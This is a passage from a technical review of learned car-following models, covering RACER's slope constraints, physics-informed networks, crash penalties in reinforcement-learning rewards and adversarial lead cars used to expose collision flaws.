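| Maximum gap: gap (m) | 0.394 | 22.761 | crash | 2.573 |

At the minimum setting, the acceleration errors are almost equal, but the linear model's gap error is more than five times RACER's. Measurement noise probably accounts for most of the acceleration error. Li and colleagues calculated each acceleration from two speed readings a tenth of a second apart, so a random error of 0.014 m/s in each reading would produce an RMSE of 0.2 m/s². When they used readings half a second apart, the acceleration errors fell to between 0.099 and 0.115 m/s².

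The plain LSTM violated the gap condition about 60 per cent of the time at this setting, while RACER never did. But the LSTM's gap error was only about 4 cm larger than RACER's, and the LSTM did not crash. A model can evidently violate the condition often and still drive well, at least for a short time behind a gently oscillating leader.

### The crash at the maximum gap

At the maximum setting, the plain LSTM's predictions on the test data agreed well with the recorded accelerations. When the same network controlled the follower, the follower accelerated erratically and hit the leader. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a car-following model by letting it drive, not only by checking its acceleration predictions.

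The crash happened at the maximum setting, even though that setting leaves more room. One possible reason is that the car reacts less strongly to the gap there, which makes the reaction harder to learn. In the fitted linear model, $k_1$ is 0.052 at the minimum setting and 0.018 at the maximum, so a gap that is 2 m too short should lower the acceleration by 0.10 m/s² at the minimum setting and 0.036 m/s² at the maximum. If noise alone produced an RMSE of 0.200 m/s², a network that missed this reaction entirely would have an RMSE of about 0.225 m/s² at the minimum setting but only 0.203 m/s² at the maximum, where training would therefore do little to correct it. These figures are rough because the linear model fitted the maximum setting poorly, and nobody has tested this explanation.

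The crash is also limited evidence, since it comes from one car and one pattern of leader speeds. Li and colleagues do not report whether the LSTM would crash again after retraining. RACER differs from the plain LSTM in the structure of its inputs as well as in the penalty, so the comparison does not establish that the penalty prevented a crash. The obvious control would have been RACER with the same inputs and all three $\lambda$ set to zero.

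The experiment shows that a test can easily miss the problem. Li and colleagues first presented RACER at a machine-learning workshop in 2023, with results only for half-second accelerations. None of the models crashed in those results, and the plain LSTM just looked somewhat less accurate, with a gap error of 0.56 m compared with RACER's 0.30 m. The crash appears in the longer version, which a transport engineering journal published in 2025.

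### Physics-informed networks

Another way to guide a network is to train it to agree with a hand-written equation as well as with the data. Mo, Shi and Di (2020), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, use the loss

$$L = \alpha\,\frac{1}{N_O}\sum_{i=1}^{N_O}\big(\hat a_i - a_i\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N_C}\sum_{j=1}^{N_C}\big(\hat a_j - a_j^{\text{eq}}\big)^2$$

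The first sum runs over recorded states. The second runs over collocation states, which are invented combinations of gap, speed and relative speed. These have no recorded acceleration, so the target $a_j^{\text{eq}}$ comes from an equation such as the IDM, fitted beforehand to the same data. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much each sum counts.

Collocation states are a sensible remedy for compounding error because they can cover the unfamiliar states a drifting follower reaches. However, Mo and colleagues measured the benefit as a lower error in predicted acceleration, which is an open-loop score. A 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, also reports that these networks perform substantially better than equations or plain networks, particularly when data are scarce.

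The physics-informed network in the RACER study uses the linear model as its equation. In the loss as Li and colleagues write it, both sums are over the same recorded states, so the loss does not guide the network outside those states. The network did not crash at either setting, but at the minimum setting it violated each of the speed and gap conditions about half of the time.

The network can violate the conditions even though the linear model it was imitating never does, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. At the minimum setting, for example, the linear model's acceleration rises by 0.052 m/s² for each metre of gap. Adding a ripple of 0.02 m/s² that repeats every metre would raise an RMSE of 0.207 by only 0.0005. But the ripple's own slope reaches 0.126, enough to reverse the total slope over 36 per cent of all gaps. The violation rate depends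 only on the sign of the slope, so a rate near 50 per cent may just mean that the network's response to the gap is weak and slightly bumpy.

The equation also has to be good. Zhong, Kontar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Physics and AI Synergy in Car-following Models*, combined four equations with four types of network on 16 stop-and-go trajectories. Training with either of the two simplest equations gave larger position errors than training the network alone. The maximum-gap results in the RACER study fit this pattern. The linear model's maximum gap was off by 22.8 m, that of the network that imitated it by 2.6 m, and RACER's by 0.4 m.

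Collision counts are available from *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*. The researchers trained each type of model on one dataset at a time and simulated it on three, with these total numbers of collisions:

| Training data | Plain network | Physics-informed network | IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, I-80 freeway | 149 | 108 | 0 |
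| NGSIM, US-101 freeway | 127 | 76 | 0 |
| HighD | 249 | 162 | 0 |

The physics-informed networks used the IDM as their equation. The IDM had no collisions, but training a network to resemble it removed only about a third of the network's collisions. With the I-80 data, the gap error rose from 7.7 to 9.3 while collisions fell.

### Putting the rule somewhere else

A designer can also keep the hand-written model separate and let it share control with the network. According to Mo and colleagues, the 2018 hybrid by Yang and colleagues works this way. Its hand-written part is the Gipps model, which calculates the highest speed from which the follower can still stop in time if the leader suddenly brakes to a standstill. In the simplified form given by Treiber and Kesting, with a reaction time $\Delta t$ and a braking rate $b$ for both cars, that speed is

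$$v_{\text{safe}} = -b\,\Delta t + \sqrt{b^2\Delta t^2 + v_l^2 + 2b\,(s - s_0)}$$

Yang and colleagues trained the two models independently and combined their outputs, choosing the weights to avoid collisions. However, a weighted average can exceed the safe speed given by the Gipps model. If the safe speed is 20 m/s and the network's output is 26 m/s, equal weights give 23 m/s. Using the lower of the two models' speeds would prevent this.

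The three slope conditions can also be built into the network's structure. *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories* (2026) uses this approach for the relation between speed and traffic density. If all the weights are positive and all the nonlinear functions are increasing, the output must increase with every input. A car-following network of this kind, with the gap, the relative speed and the negative of the follower's speed as inputs, would satisfy the three conditions in every state without any penalty. For a hand-written formula, a researcher can check the conditions on paper. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) does this by differentiating a model separately for each driving regime.

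Knowledge-informed training changes the training data instead. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* trains a small network on suitable accelerations suggested by DeepSeek V2.5, a general-purpose language model, for 10,000 invented traffic situations. DeepSeek answered five times for each situation, and the training data kept the most common answer. The training also included a slope penalty much like RACER's, although the search for the best settings reduced the weight of its speed condition to zero.

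The finished network had no collisions on the three datasets. Three versions without the slope penalty had none either, so the penalty cannot be the reason, although it did lower the gap error by 7 per cent. The invented situations are a more likely reason. They include gaps as short as 0.1 m and speeds of up to 40 m/s, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain hardly any examples of cars that close together at high speed. But the invented relative speeds never exceed 5 m/s in either direction, so the network had no examples of approaching a stationary car at motorway speed.

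### The claim of complete safety

RACER's penalty for breaking the rational driving constraints (RDC) is a soft term in its loss. Training balances it against the prediction error, averaged over the training states, and nothing checks or corrects the slopes once the car is driving. Li and colleagues nevertheless call the enforcement hard, and their table comparing types of model describes RACER's safety guarantee as "Complete through RDC enforcement". They criticize the physics-informed network for also relying on a soft term, which they say cannot guarantee that it follows the physics.

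The finding of zero violations is based on roughly 600 test states at most. Consecutive states are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical, so the number of independent checks is much smaller. All the states come from ordinary following, so they contain no information about the slopes at, say, 30 m/s and a gap of 5 m, where a violation would matter most.

Suppose, however, that a model did satisfy the three conditions in every state. It could still crash, and the linear model from the same study proves it. At the maximum gap setting, the fit gave a weight $k_1$ of 0.018 to the gap term and a weight $k_2$ of 0.105 to the relative speed. The target gap is 2.489 s of travel ($\tau$) plus a negligible 0.0003 m ($\eta$). The slopes are the same everywhere:

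$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial v} = -k_1\tau = -0.045, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial s} = k_1 = 0.018, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial \Delta v} = k_2 = 0.105$$

All three have the required sign. Now let the follower travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a stationary car 75 m ahead. That is almost exactly the gap the model keeps behind a leader at 30 m/s, so the first term nearly vanishes:

$$a = 0.018\,(75 - 0.0003 - 74.67) + 0.105 \times (-30) = 0.006 - 3.15 = -3.14 \text{ m/s}^2$$

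To stop within 75 m, the follower has to brake at an average of $30^2/(2 \times 75) = 6$ m/s². A car with good tyres on a dry road can do this, but the model brakes about half as hard.

It does not make up for this later. Since the leader is stationary, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, and the model becomes an equation for the gap alone:

$$\ddot s + (k_1\tau + k_2)\,\dot s + k_1 s = k_1\eta \approx 0$$

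$$s(t) \approx e^{-0.0749t}\big[75\cos(0.1113t) - 219\sin(0.1113t)\big]$$

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Model's braking (m/s²) | Braking needed to stop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 30.0 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 46.6 | 26.8 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 23.7 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| 2.96 | 0 | 20.6 | 3.1 | none possible |

The follower hits the stationary car after about 3 s, at about 21 m/s (74 km/h). Its braking hardly changes before the collision because, as the follower slows, the relative-speed term weakens and the gap term grows barely enough to compensate.

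In ordinary traffic the same equation brakes more than enough. If the car 75 m ahead is travelling at 25 m/s, the follower needs to brake at 0.17 m/s² to avoid contact, and the model brakes at 0.52 m/s². But the model's braking grows in proportion to the closing speed, while the braking needed grows with the square of that speed. At 75 m, the model's initial braking is too weak when the closing speed exceeds about 16 m/s. The slope conditions allow this because they specify only the direction of each response. The IDM has a squared braking term, and with typical values it would command about 27 m/s² in the emergency above. This is more than the car can deliver, but braking at its limit of about 8 m/s², it would stop in 56 m.

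The fitted model is locally stable by Ward and Wilson's criterion, but its gap still overshoots the target before settling. Behind a stationary car the target gap is $\eta$, a third of a millimetre, so overshooting it means a collision. Even a follower that starts from rest 50 m behind a parked car accelerates towards it and hits it after 19 s, at 1.6 m/s.

This counterexample concerns the conditions. RACER itself might brake harder in the same emergency, but Li and colleagues did not simulate one. They acknowledge that their data lack situations such as sudden braking before a queue, and that their error figures are a best case. It is also unfair to fault the linear model for failing in an emergency, because they fitted it to ordinary driving. Gunter and colleagues had recorded how the cars reacted to abrupt drops in the leader's speed, but those runs were not part of the training. The cruise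 control of the car in question has a minimum speed of 25 mph (40 km/h), so none of the models could have learned how to stop from its recordings.

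## What the reward tells a reinforcement-learning model about safety

The training data in the RACER study contained no emergencies. Reinforcement learning can supply them, since a simulated follower can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. Whether the model learns to avoid crashes depends on how much a crash lowers its reward. In several published designs, a crash lowers the reward only slightly, and one of these designs relies partly on a separate braking rule to prevent crashes.

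### How DDPG learns to follow

DDPG trains two neural networks. The actor takes the follower's speed, the relative speed and the gap, and returns an acceleration. The critic takes the same state plus an acceleration, and estimates the total reward that the follower will collect from then on. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The actor returns an acceleration, and the program adds random noise so that the follower also tries other actions.
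2. The simulator moves both cars and calculates the reward $r$. The leader follows a recorded or computer-generated speed profile.
3. The program stores the state $x$, the action $a$, the reward and the new state $x'$ in a memory, and draws a random batch of earlier experiences from it.
4. For each experience in the batch, it moves the critic's estimate $Q(x,a)$ towards the target $y$ below.
5. It adjusts the actor $\mu$ so that the critic's estimates for its accelerations rise.

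$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'\big(x', \mu'(x')\big)$$

$Q'$ and $\mu'$ are copies of the two networks, updated slowly to keep the target from shifting too fast. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. With steps of 0.1 s, a reward 3 s ahead keeps 74 per cent of its weight if $\gamma$ is 0.99, 21 per cent if it is 0.95, and 4 per cent if it is 0.90. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² takes almost 7 s to stop from 20 m/s. With $\gamma = 0.90$, a crash can therefore become unavoidable before it noticeably affects the critic's estimate.

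The critic's estimates can also be arbitrarily bad for actions missing from its memory, and the errors build up because each estimate feeds into the next (Li and Okhrin, 2021, *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience*). Hard braking close to the vehicle ahead is one such action if training rarely produces that situation.

### A reward for driving like a person

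Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used DDPG to train a model to imitate 20 drivers in Shanghai. At each step, the reward depended on how closely the model matched the recorded driver's speed in some versions and gap in others. The best version used speed and a one-second reaction delay. Its error was 5 per cent in speed and 18 per cent in the gap, or about 3 m at these drivers' average gap of 17.5 m. The IDM and three data-driven models all had larger errors.

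The gap version of the reward uses the same logarithm of the relative gap error as the *FollowNet* reward, but without the floor of 1 or the collision penalty. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, presumably a misprint, since it would then reward large errors.) A gap that is 10 per cent off earns 2.3 points. A follower that touches the leader earns nothing, the same as one that leaves twice the recorded gap, because both have an error of 100 per cent. The speed version ignores the gap.

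Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not deal with absolute safety, and write that a separate collision-avoidance system must handle it.

### A reward for safety, efficiency and comfort

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the model directly for good driving instead of comparing it with a recorded driver. They used 1,341 events from the I-80 freeway. The minimum time to collision was below 5 s in about 8 per cent of the model's events, compared with nearly 35 per cent for the recorded drivers.

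That is an improvement by this measure, but the reward already penalized any time to collision below 7 s, so the result mainly confirms that the training achieved what the reward was designed to encourage. The 2019 paper describes no separate braking rule and gives no collision count.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020) published a revised version under the same title in a transport journal. Its reward is

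$$r = w_1 F_{\text{TTC}} + w_2 F_{\text{headway}} - w_3\,\frac{j^2}{3600}, \qquad w_1 = w_2 = w_3 = 1$$

$F_{\text{TTC}}$ is $\ln(\text{TTC}/4)$ when the time to collision is between 0 and 4 s, and zero otherwise. $F_{\text{headway}}$ is a bell-like curve fitted to the recorded drivers' time headways, with a peak of 0.66 at 1.26 s. The last term penalizes jerk, $j$. The table applies the formula to single steps of a follower travelling at 20 m/s.

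| Situation | Safety | Headway | Jerk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speeds, headway 1.26 s | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Equal speeds, headway 2 s | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Equal speeds, headway 0.8 s | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Equal speeds, headway 0.3 s | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Closing at 10 m/s, 20 m away | −0.69 | 0.57 | 0 | −0.12 |
| The same, with braking rising from 0 to 3 m/s² in one step | −0.69 | 0.57 | −0.25 | −0.37 |
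| Closing at 10 m/s, 1 m away | −3.69 | 0.00 | 0 | −3.69 |

The reward formula has no separate term for a crash. A follower that drives into its leader at a constant closing speed loses about 37 points over the last four seconds. Following at the ideal headway earns 6.6 points a second, which makes up the loss in less than six seconds. A follower that always stays far behind its leader scores about zero, which is less than one that follows at the ideal headway for ten seconds and then crashes.

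A car-following policy that keeps the ideal headway and never crashes still earns the highest reward, and a good learning algorithm will find that policy if it exists. The small penalty for a crash matters when no policy can do both, or when the algorithm hasn't yet found one that does.

The safety term can also start too late. At 30 m/s, a follower that brakes at no more than 3 m/s² needs at least 150 m to stop behind a stationary car, but the term stays at zero until the gap is 120 m. Meanwhile, the headway term rises as the follower gets closer. The 7 s limit in the 2019 paper would have started the penalty at 210 m. Zhu and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 9 s and found little difference, but congested freeway traffic contains few approaches of this kind.

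### The braking rule behind the zero

The 2020 model had no collisions in training or testing. It also had a rule that overrode the actor and braked at 3 m/s² whenever the gap fell below

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v \times 1\text{ s} + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 3} - \frac{v_l^2}{2 \times 3}$$

This is the distance a follower needs if the leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the follower does the same one second later. Zhu and colleagues counted 447 collisions in 3,000 training episodes without the rule, or about one for every seven episodes.

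That figure includes the early episodes, before the follower had learned anything, and the effects of the random noise that DDPG adds to its actions, so it is not the finished model's crash rate. The paper doesn't report how many times the trained actor collides on the 403 test events without the noise and the rule. The actor and the rule together produced the zero collisions, so that result doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

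Keeping the rule on during training speeds up learning, because crashes no longer cut episodes short. But it also leaves no crashes in the critic's memory, so the actor may never have learned to avoid them by itself. If someone later removed the rule, the car would depend on the actor to avoid crashes without it, which training never required.

The rule can also trigger needless braking. A follower travelling at 20 m/s with the headway that the reward favours, 1.26 s, is 25.2 m behind the leader. If the leader is 0.8 m/s slower, the gap is already at the threshold, and any further closing triggers braking at 3 m/s². The time to collision is then about 31 s, and braking at 0.01 m/s² would be enough. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the rule took over. The model's average jerk was 0.63 m/s³, compared with 1.73 m/s³ for the recorded drivers, but that average could still include one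 jump to 3 m/s² braking every five seconds.

### Synthetic leaders and full braking

In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) criticize earlier reinforcement-learning models, including those by Zhu and colleagues, for limiting acceleration so tightly that the models cannot brake fully. They write that such models are only designed for situations that are not safety-critical.

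A numerical example supports the criticism. Suppose a follower and its leader are both travelling at 15 m/s with a headway of 1.26 s, and the leader makes an emergency stop at 9 m/s². The follower has 31.4 m to stop, so it needs to brake at 3.6 m/s². If it can brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the leader at 6 m/s, even if it reacts instantly. The 2020 braking rule does not help, because it commands the same 3 m/s² and is designed for a leader that brakes no harder than that.

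The model by Hart and colleagues can brake at up to 9 m/s². They trained it with synthetic leaders instead of recorded ones, which gives an unlimited supply of training data. The leader's speed varies randomly around an average of 7.5 m/s and sometimes drops to zero. It never exceeds 60 km/h, so training did not cover motorway speeds. The published settings imply that the leader's speed typically changes by 1.2 m/s in a tenth of a second, which no real car can do, so either the training was much harsher than real traffic or the researchers generated the speeds with a longer time step.

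The reward has three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{safe}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{gap}} - 0.004\left(\frac{j}{2}\right)^2$$

The gap term is highest, at 1, when the follower is 2 m plus 1.5 s of travel behind the leader. The safety term depends on the braking needed to avoid a crash:

$$r_{\text{safe}} = -\tanh\left(\frac{b_{\text{kin}} - 2}{9}\right) \text{ if } b_{\text{kin}} > 2, \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad b_{\text{kin}} = \frac{(v - v_l)^2}{s}$$

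$b_{\text{kin}}$ is a better danger signal than time to collision because the braking needed grows with the square of the closing speed. The true minimum braking is half of $b_{\text{kin}}$, so the penalty starts when the follower needs to brake at 1 m/s², earlier than the formula suggests. The tanh function caps the penalty at 1 per step to keep training stable. The penalty for the worst possible danger is therefore only twice the reward for perfect following.

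| Design | Leader | Range of acceleration (m/s²) | Discount factor | Separate braking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like model | recorded | −3 to 3 | 0.90 | left to another system |
| Velocity control, 2019 | recorded | −3 to 3 | 0.99 | none described |
| Velocity control, 2020 | recorded | −3 to 3 | 0.90 | yes |
| Synthetic leaders, 2021 | random | −9 to 2 | 0.95 | none described |

The model did not crash in any of the published tests. In one test, the leader braked at 9 m/s² to a stop, and the follower braked at up to about 5 m/s². This test was less severe than the leader's braking suggests, because at its speed and gap the follower could have avoided a crash by braking at about 3 m/s² if it had started at once.

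Hart and colleagues also ran the model and the IDM behind 15 leaders recorded in Naples. The lowest time to collision was 1.99 s for the learned model and 2.04 s for the IDM, which kept slightly larger gaps. Apart from that minimum, the learned model's times to collision were mostly higher. In a separate comparison with parameters fitted to a Naples driver, the IDM earned 98 per cent as much reward as the model trained on that reward. The learned model did well without training on recorded followers, but these results give little reason to replace the IDM with it.

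In reinforcement learning's favour, the trained model reacts to small speed differences even though the reward does not penalise them directly. Only the safety term contains the relative speed, and that term is zero unless the follower is closing in fast. The model learns to react early because this prevents later penalties. The critic can attribute a penalty to the moments that led to it, as long as they are recent enough that discounting does not make the penalty negligible.

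### The crash rates a reward would accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed a way to measure how much crashing a reward tolerates. They compare three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. There is some probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total reward $G$:

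$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose that a successful 10 km trip earns 100 points, a trip that ends in a crash halfway loses 50 points in total, and a parked car earns nothing. Driving then scores the same on average as staying parked when the share of successful trips, $p$, is one third. At that rate the car crashes on two trips out of three, or once every 10 km, and any car that crashes less often scores better than a parked one.

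Knox and colleagues could apply the test to nine published rewards for automated driving, which cover driving in general rather than car-following. One comes from a racing game. Seven of the nine give a higher score to a trip that is certain to crash halfway than to staying parked. Under the strictest of the nine, a car would be acceptable even if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

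Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. When the penalty is too high, a model that still crashes constantly learns not to move, and then it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but argue that it is a problem with the training. They suggest starting with a model that already drives better, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. In practice, all eight research teams that described their process had tuned their rewards by hand until the behaviour looked right.

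The sign of the ordinary reward matters as well as the size of the penalty. In a tutorial by MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, the reward for a cruise controller at each step is

$$r_t = -\left(0.1\,e_t^2 + u_{t-1}^2\right) + M_t$$

where $e$ is the speed error, $u$ is the control input, and $M$ is 1 when the speed error is at most 0.5 m/s and 0 otherwise. A crash has no cost of its own and simply ends the run. For a follower that is doing well, this is a loss, because it misses out on future points. But a follower with a speed error of 5 m/s loses 2.5 points at every step, and a crash puts an end to that. *FollowNet* avoided the problem with its floor of one point per step.

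### Short gaps at equal speeds

When both cars have the same speed, the safety terms used by Zhu and colleagues in 2020 and by Hart and colleagues do not penalize a short gap. Only the headway or gap term lowers the reward, and it falls towards zero without becoming negative. That is why headways of 0.8 s and 2 s earn the same reward in the first table.

The 2020 model, for example, kept an average headway of 1.24 s, compared with 1.61 s for the recorded drivers. It avoided the very short headways that some drivers kept, but on average it left less room for a leader that suddenly brakes. It was safer than the drivers when measured by time to collision.

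Liu, Ma and Lai (2024), in *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, noticed that a reward based on time to collision misses short gaps. Their replacement penalizes any headway below

$$H_T = \frac{s}{v_l + \sqrt{2 \times 3 \times s}}$$

This safety term has the same defect. The headway falls below $H_T$ only if the follower would already have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to avoid a crash. For two cars travelling at 30 m/s and 9 m apart, the threshold is 0.24 s and the headway is 0.3 s, so there is no penalty. Liu and colleagues report a lower collision risk and 10 per cent less jerk than existing models, but the safety term cannot have produced these results by discouraging short gaps between cars at equal speeds.

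Shi, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following*, tested how shorter target gaps affect safety. They trained followers with a reward like the 2020 one and ran a line of them behind a leader whose speed oscillated. When they cut the target headway from 1.26 s to 0.8 s, the safety score fell from 0.586 to −1.661. If the score is the logarithm used in the reward, time to collision fell from about 7 s to 0.8 s. The IDM did almost as badly with a shorter headway, so the problem is the target rather than reinforcement learning. A version that also accounted for the car behind still scored 0.581 at a headway of 0.83 s.

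### Harsh braking, late braking and model predictive control

If the reward gives comfort too little weight, the follower has little reason to brake smoothly. This probably explains the rough ride of the DDPG follower in *FollowNet*, whose reward had no comfort term. Liu and colleagues say the 2020 model by Zhu and colleagues is uncomfortable, citing a test on several datasets, apparently the one in *FollowNet*. But the *FollowNet* follower had a different reward from the 2020 model, so its rough ride is not good evidence against that model.

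Too much weight on comfort delays braking. In the reward by Hart and colleagues, going from no braking to 5 m/s² in a single step brings a penalty of 2.5 points, while building up to it over a full second brings a penalty of 0.25. At 15 m/s behind a stopped car, the slower build-up uses about 7 m more of the gap. The 2.25 points saved equal the penalty for just over two steps at the highest danger level, so the follower should still brake fairly quickly if a crash is close. With ten times the weight on jerk, the saving would equal the penalty for more than two seconds of extreme danger. These effects are calculated from the reward, as Hart and colleagues chose the weights by experiment and published no results for other comfort weights.

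Comparing reinforcement learning with model predictive control shows how a comfortable ride can hide a loss of following distance. Model predictive control, a conventional method, uses a model of the car to find the best accelerations for the next few seconds, applies the first one, and repeats the calculation. In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) gave both methods the same cost function, with equal weights on gap error, control effort and jerk.

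DDPG trained on starting gaps that were at most 5 m too long or too short. In that range its cost was 5.8 per cent above the optimum. When another car cut in and left the gap 10 to 20 m too short, its cost was 17.2 per cent above the optimum, and its performance worsened as the gap moved further from the training range. Model predictive control stayed within 0.1 per cent of the optimum in both cases.

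The order reversed when the simulated car had delays and power limits that neither method had allowed for. Over three standard driving cycles, model predictive control's total cost was between 7.5 and 52.2 per cent higher than DDPG's, because DDPG drove more smoothly. But model predictive control kept the gap more accurately. In the most aggressive cycle, its gap was never more than 1.2 m too short, compared with 2.2 m for DDPG.

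None of these figures measures crashes. The controllers in this study receive the gap error but not the gap itself, and the cost has no collision term. At 10 m/s, the target gap is 10 m plus a standstill distance. If the standstill distance is 10 m or less, a follower that is 20 m too close has already hit the leader, but the cost penalizes this only as a large gap error.

Zhu and colleagues also report that their model did slightly better than model predictive control and ran more than 200 times faster. However, their predictive controller looked only one second ahead. Lin and colleagues found that the cost was 15 times the optimum with a 2.5 s horizon, but within 2.2 per cent of the optimum with a 2.8 s horizon. Their cost function makes this change unusually abrupt, so the figures do not apply directly here, but one second is very short for a car that needs several seconds to stop.

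## A lead car trained to cause collisions, and a braking rule that helps

Recorded or random driving by the lead car seldom produces the exact sequence of movements that a particular follower handles badly. Researchers at the University of Surrey therefore trained the lead car too, rewarding it for getting the follower to hit it. Testing with this leader revealed a flaw that ten hours of ordinary testing had missed. The same group also wrote a simple braking rule and tested whether a follower trained with the rule still drives safely once the rule is switched off.

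### Ten hours without a crash

The group had two car-following models, both meant to stay 2 s behind the lead car on a simulated motorway. *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, which was trained to imitate two hours of driving by the default driver in CarMaker, a commercial vehicle simulator. The lead car in that data drove at 17 to 30 m/s and never braked harder than 2 m/s², so the model saw no emergencies in training. The second model was trained by reinforcement learning, with an actor and a critic as in DDPG.

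Each follower then drove for ten hours in five-minute episodes, on roads that ranged from dry to slippery. The lead car performed scripted manoeuvres, including emergency braking at up to 6 m/s².

| Ten-hour test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Mean headway | 1.99 s | 2.01 s |
| Minimum headway | 1.74 s | 1.11 s |
| Minimum gap | 23.8 m | 7.8 m |

On these figures, the imitation model looks like the safer of the two. It kept a longer minimum headway than the simulator's driver it learned from, whose minimum in a similar test was 1.05 s.

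### Rewarding the leader for a crash

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, replaced the scripted leader with a neural network. Every 40 ms the network receives the follower's speed and acceleration, the relative speed and the headway $h$, and returns an acceleration for the leader. Its reward is

$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{h},\ 100\right)$$

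A headway of 2 s earns 0.5 points per step, a headway of 0.5 s earns 2, and a collision earns up to 100. The network has no information about the follower's internal workings, so it has to find weaknesses by trial and error.

The leader could accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² and brake at no more than 6 m/s², and its speed had to stay within one of four ranges. For each combination of speed range and follower, the researchers trained five leaders from scratch, for 2,500 episodes each. That makes 100,000 episodes in all. The table gives the average number of collisions per 2,500 episodes.

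| Leader's speed (m/s) | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

The imitation model had 11,227 collisions in total, in 22 per cent of its episodes, and the other follower had 16. Unfamiliar speeds cannot fully explain the imitation model's collisions, because the 17 to 30 m/s range is the one in its training data.

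The leader was learning to cause crashes, so these figures are not crash rates for real traffic. It also took time to learn. Its first collision with the imitation model came after an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes, depending on the speed range, or about 20 to 86 hours of driving. A ten-hour test has only 120 episodes, so it would usually end before even a leader in training had caused a collision. The figure of 16 may also understate the second follower's weaknesses, because at 17 to 35 m/s its first collision came after an average of 2,451 of the 2,500 episodes, and longer training might well have produced more.

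### Accelerating towards a braking car

Kuutti and colleagues traced the imitation model's collisions to one flaw. The model keeps accelerating to close the gap while the headway is above 2 s, even if the leader is already braking and the follower is much faster. Some of the trained leaders alternated between high and low speed until the follower approached fast, then braked as hard as they could. Others slowed both cars down, sped away, and braked once the follower accelerated after them.

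The training data probably explain the flaw. The simulator's driver always kept a headway close to 2 s, and the leader changed speed gently. A long headway therefore usually meant that the leader was pulling away, and accelerating was correct. The data contained few cases with both a long headway and a high closing speed.

Suppose the follower is travelling at 29 m/s, 58 m behind a leader that has just braked to 12 m/s. The headway is at its 2 s target, but the cars are closing at 17 m/s, so the follower has to brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it waits another second, it has to brake at 3.5 m/s². With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the lowest in the tests, tyres allow about 3.9 m/s², so the follower must start braking within 1.2 s. The rational driving constraints from the RACER study would not rule out this flaw, because a model that ignores relative speed satisfies them.

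Kuutti and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement-learning model is much more robust. This holds for these two networks, but they differ in more than the training method. The reinforcement-learning model contains an LSTM, so it can detect from the last few readings that the leader is braking. The imitation model receives only the current speed, relative speed and headway. The group later used reinforcement learning to train a smaller network without an LSTM, and it crashed in every test.

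### Whether the follower is at fault

A test like this is informative only if the follower could have avoided the crashes. Kuutti and colleagues criticize an earlier adversarial test by Behzadan and Munir because the adversary approached the target car from behind at high speed and would be to blame for such a collision. Some later work, such as *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), disturbs the car's observations instead. A crash there may result more from the false readings than from the driving. In the Surrey tests the follower's readings were correct, and the limits on the leader were meant to keep every collision preventable.

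Those limits may have a gap. The leader could always brake at 6 m/s², but a real car can brake that hard only if the friction coefficient is above about 0.61, and 9 of the 25 coefficients in the tests were lower. Unless the simulator weakened the leader's brakes on those roads, which the paper does not mention, the leader could outbrake the follower in roughly a third of the episodes.

Even so, a careful follower would have avoided a collision. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a headway of 2 s on the most slippery road, and the leader brakes at 6 m/s² down to 12 m/s. The follower can hold its speed for about 2.5 s, then brake at 3.9 m/s² without hitting the leader. The imitation model used up that margin by accelerating.

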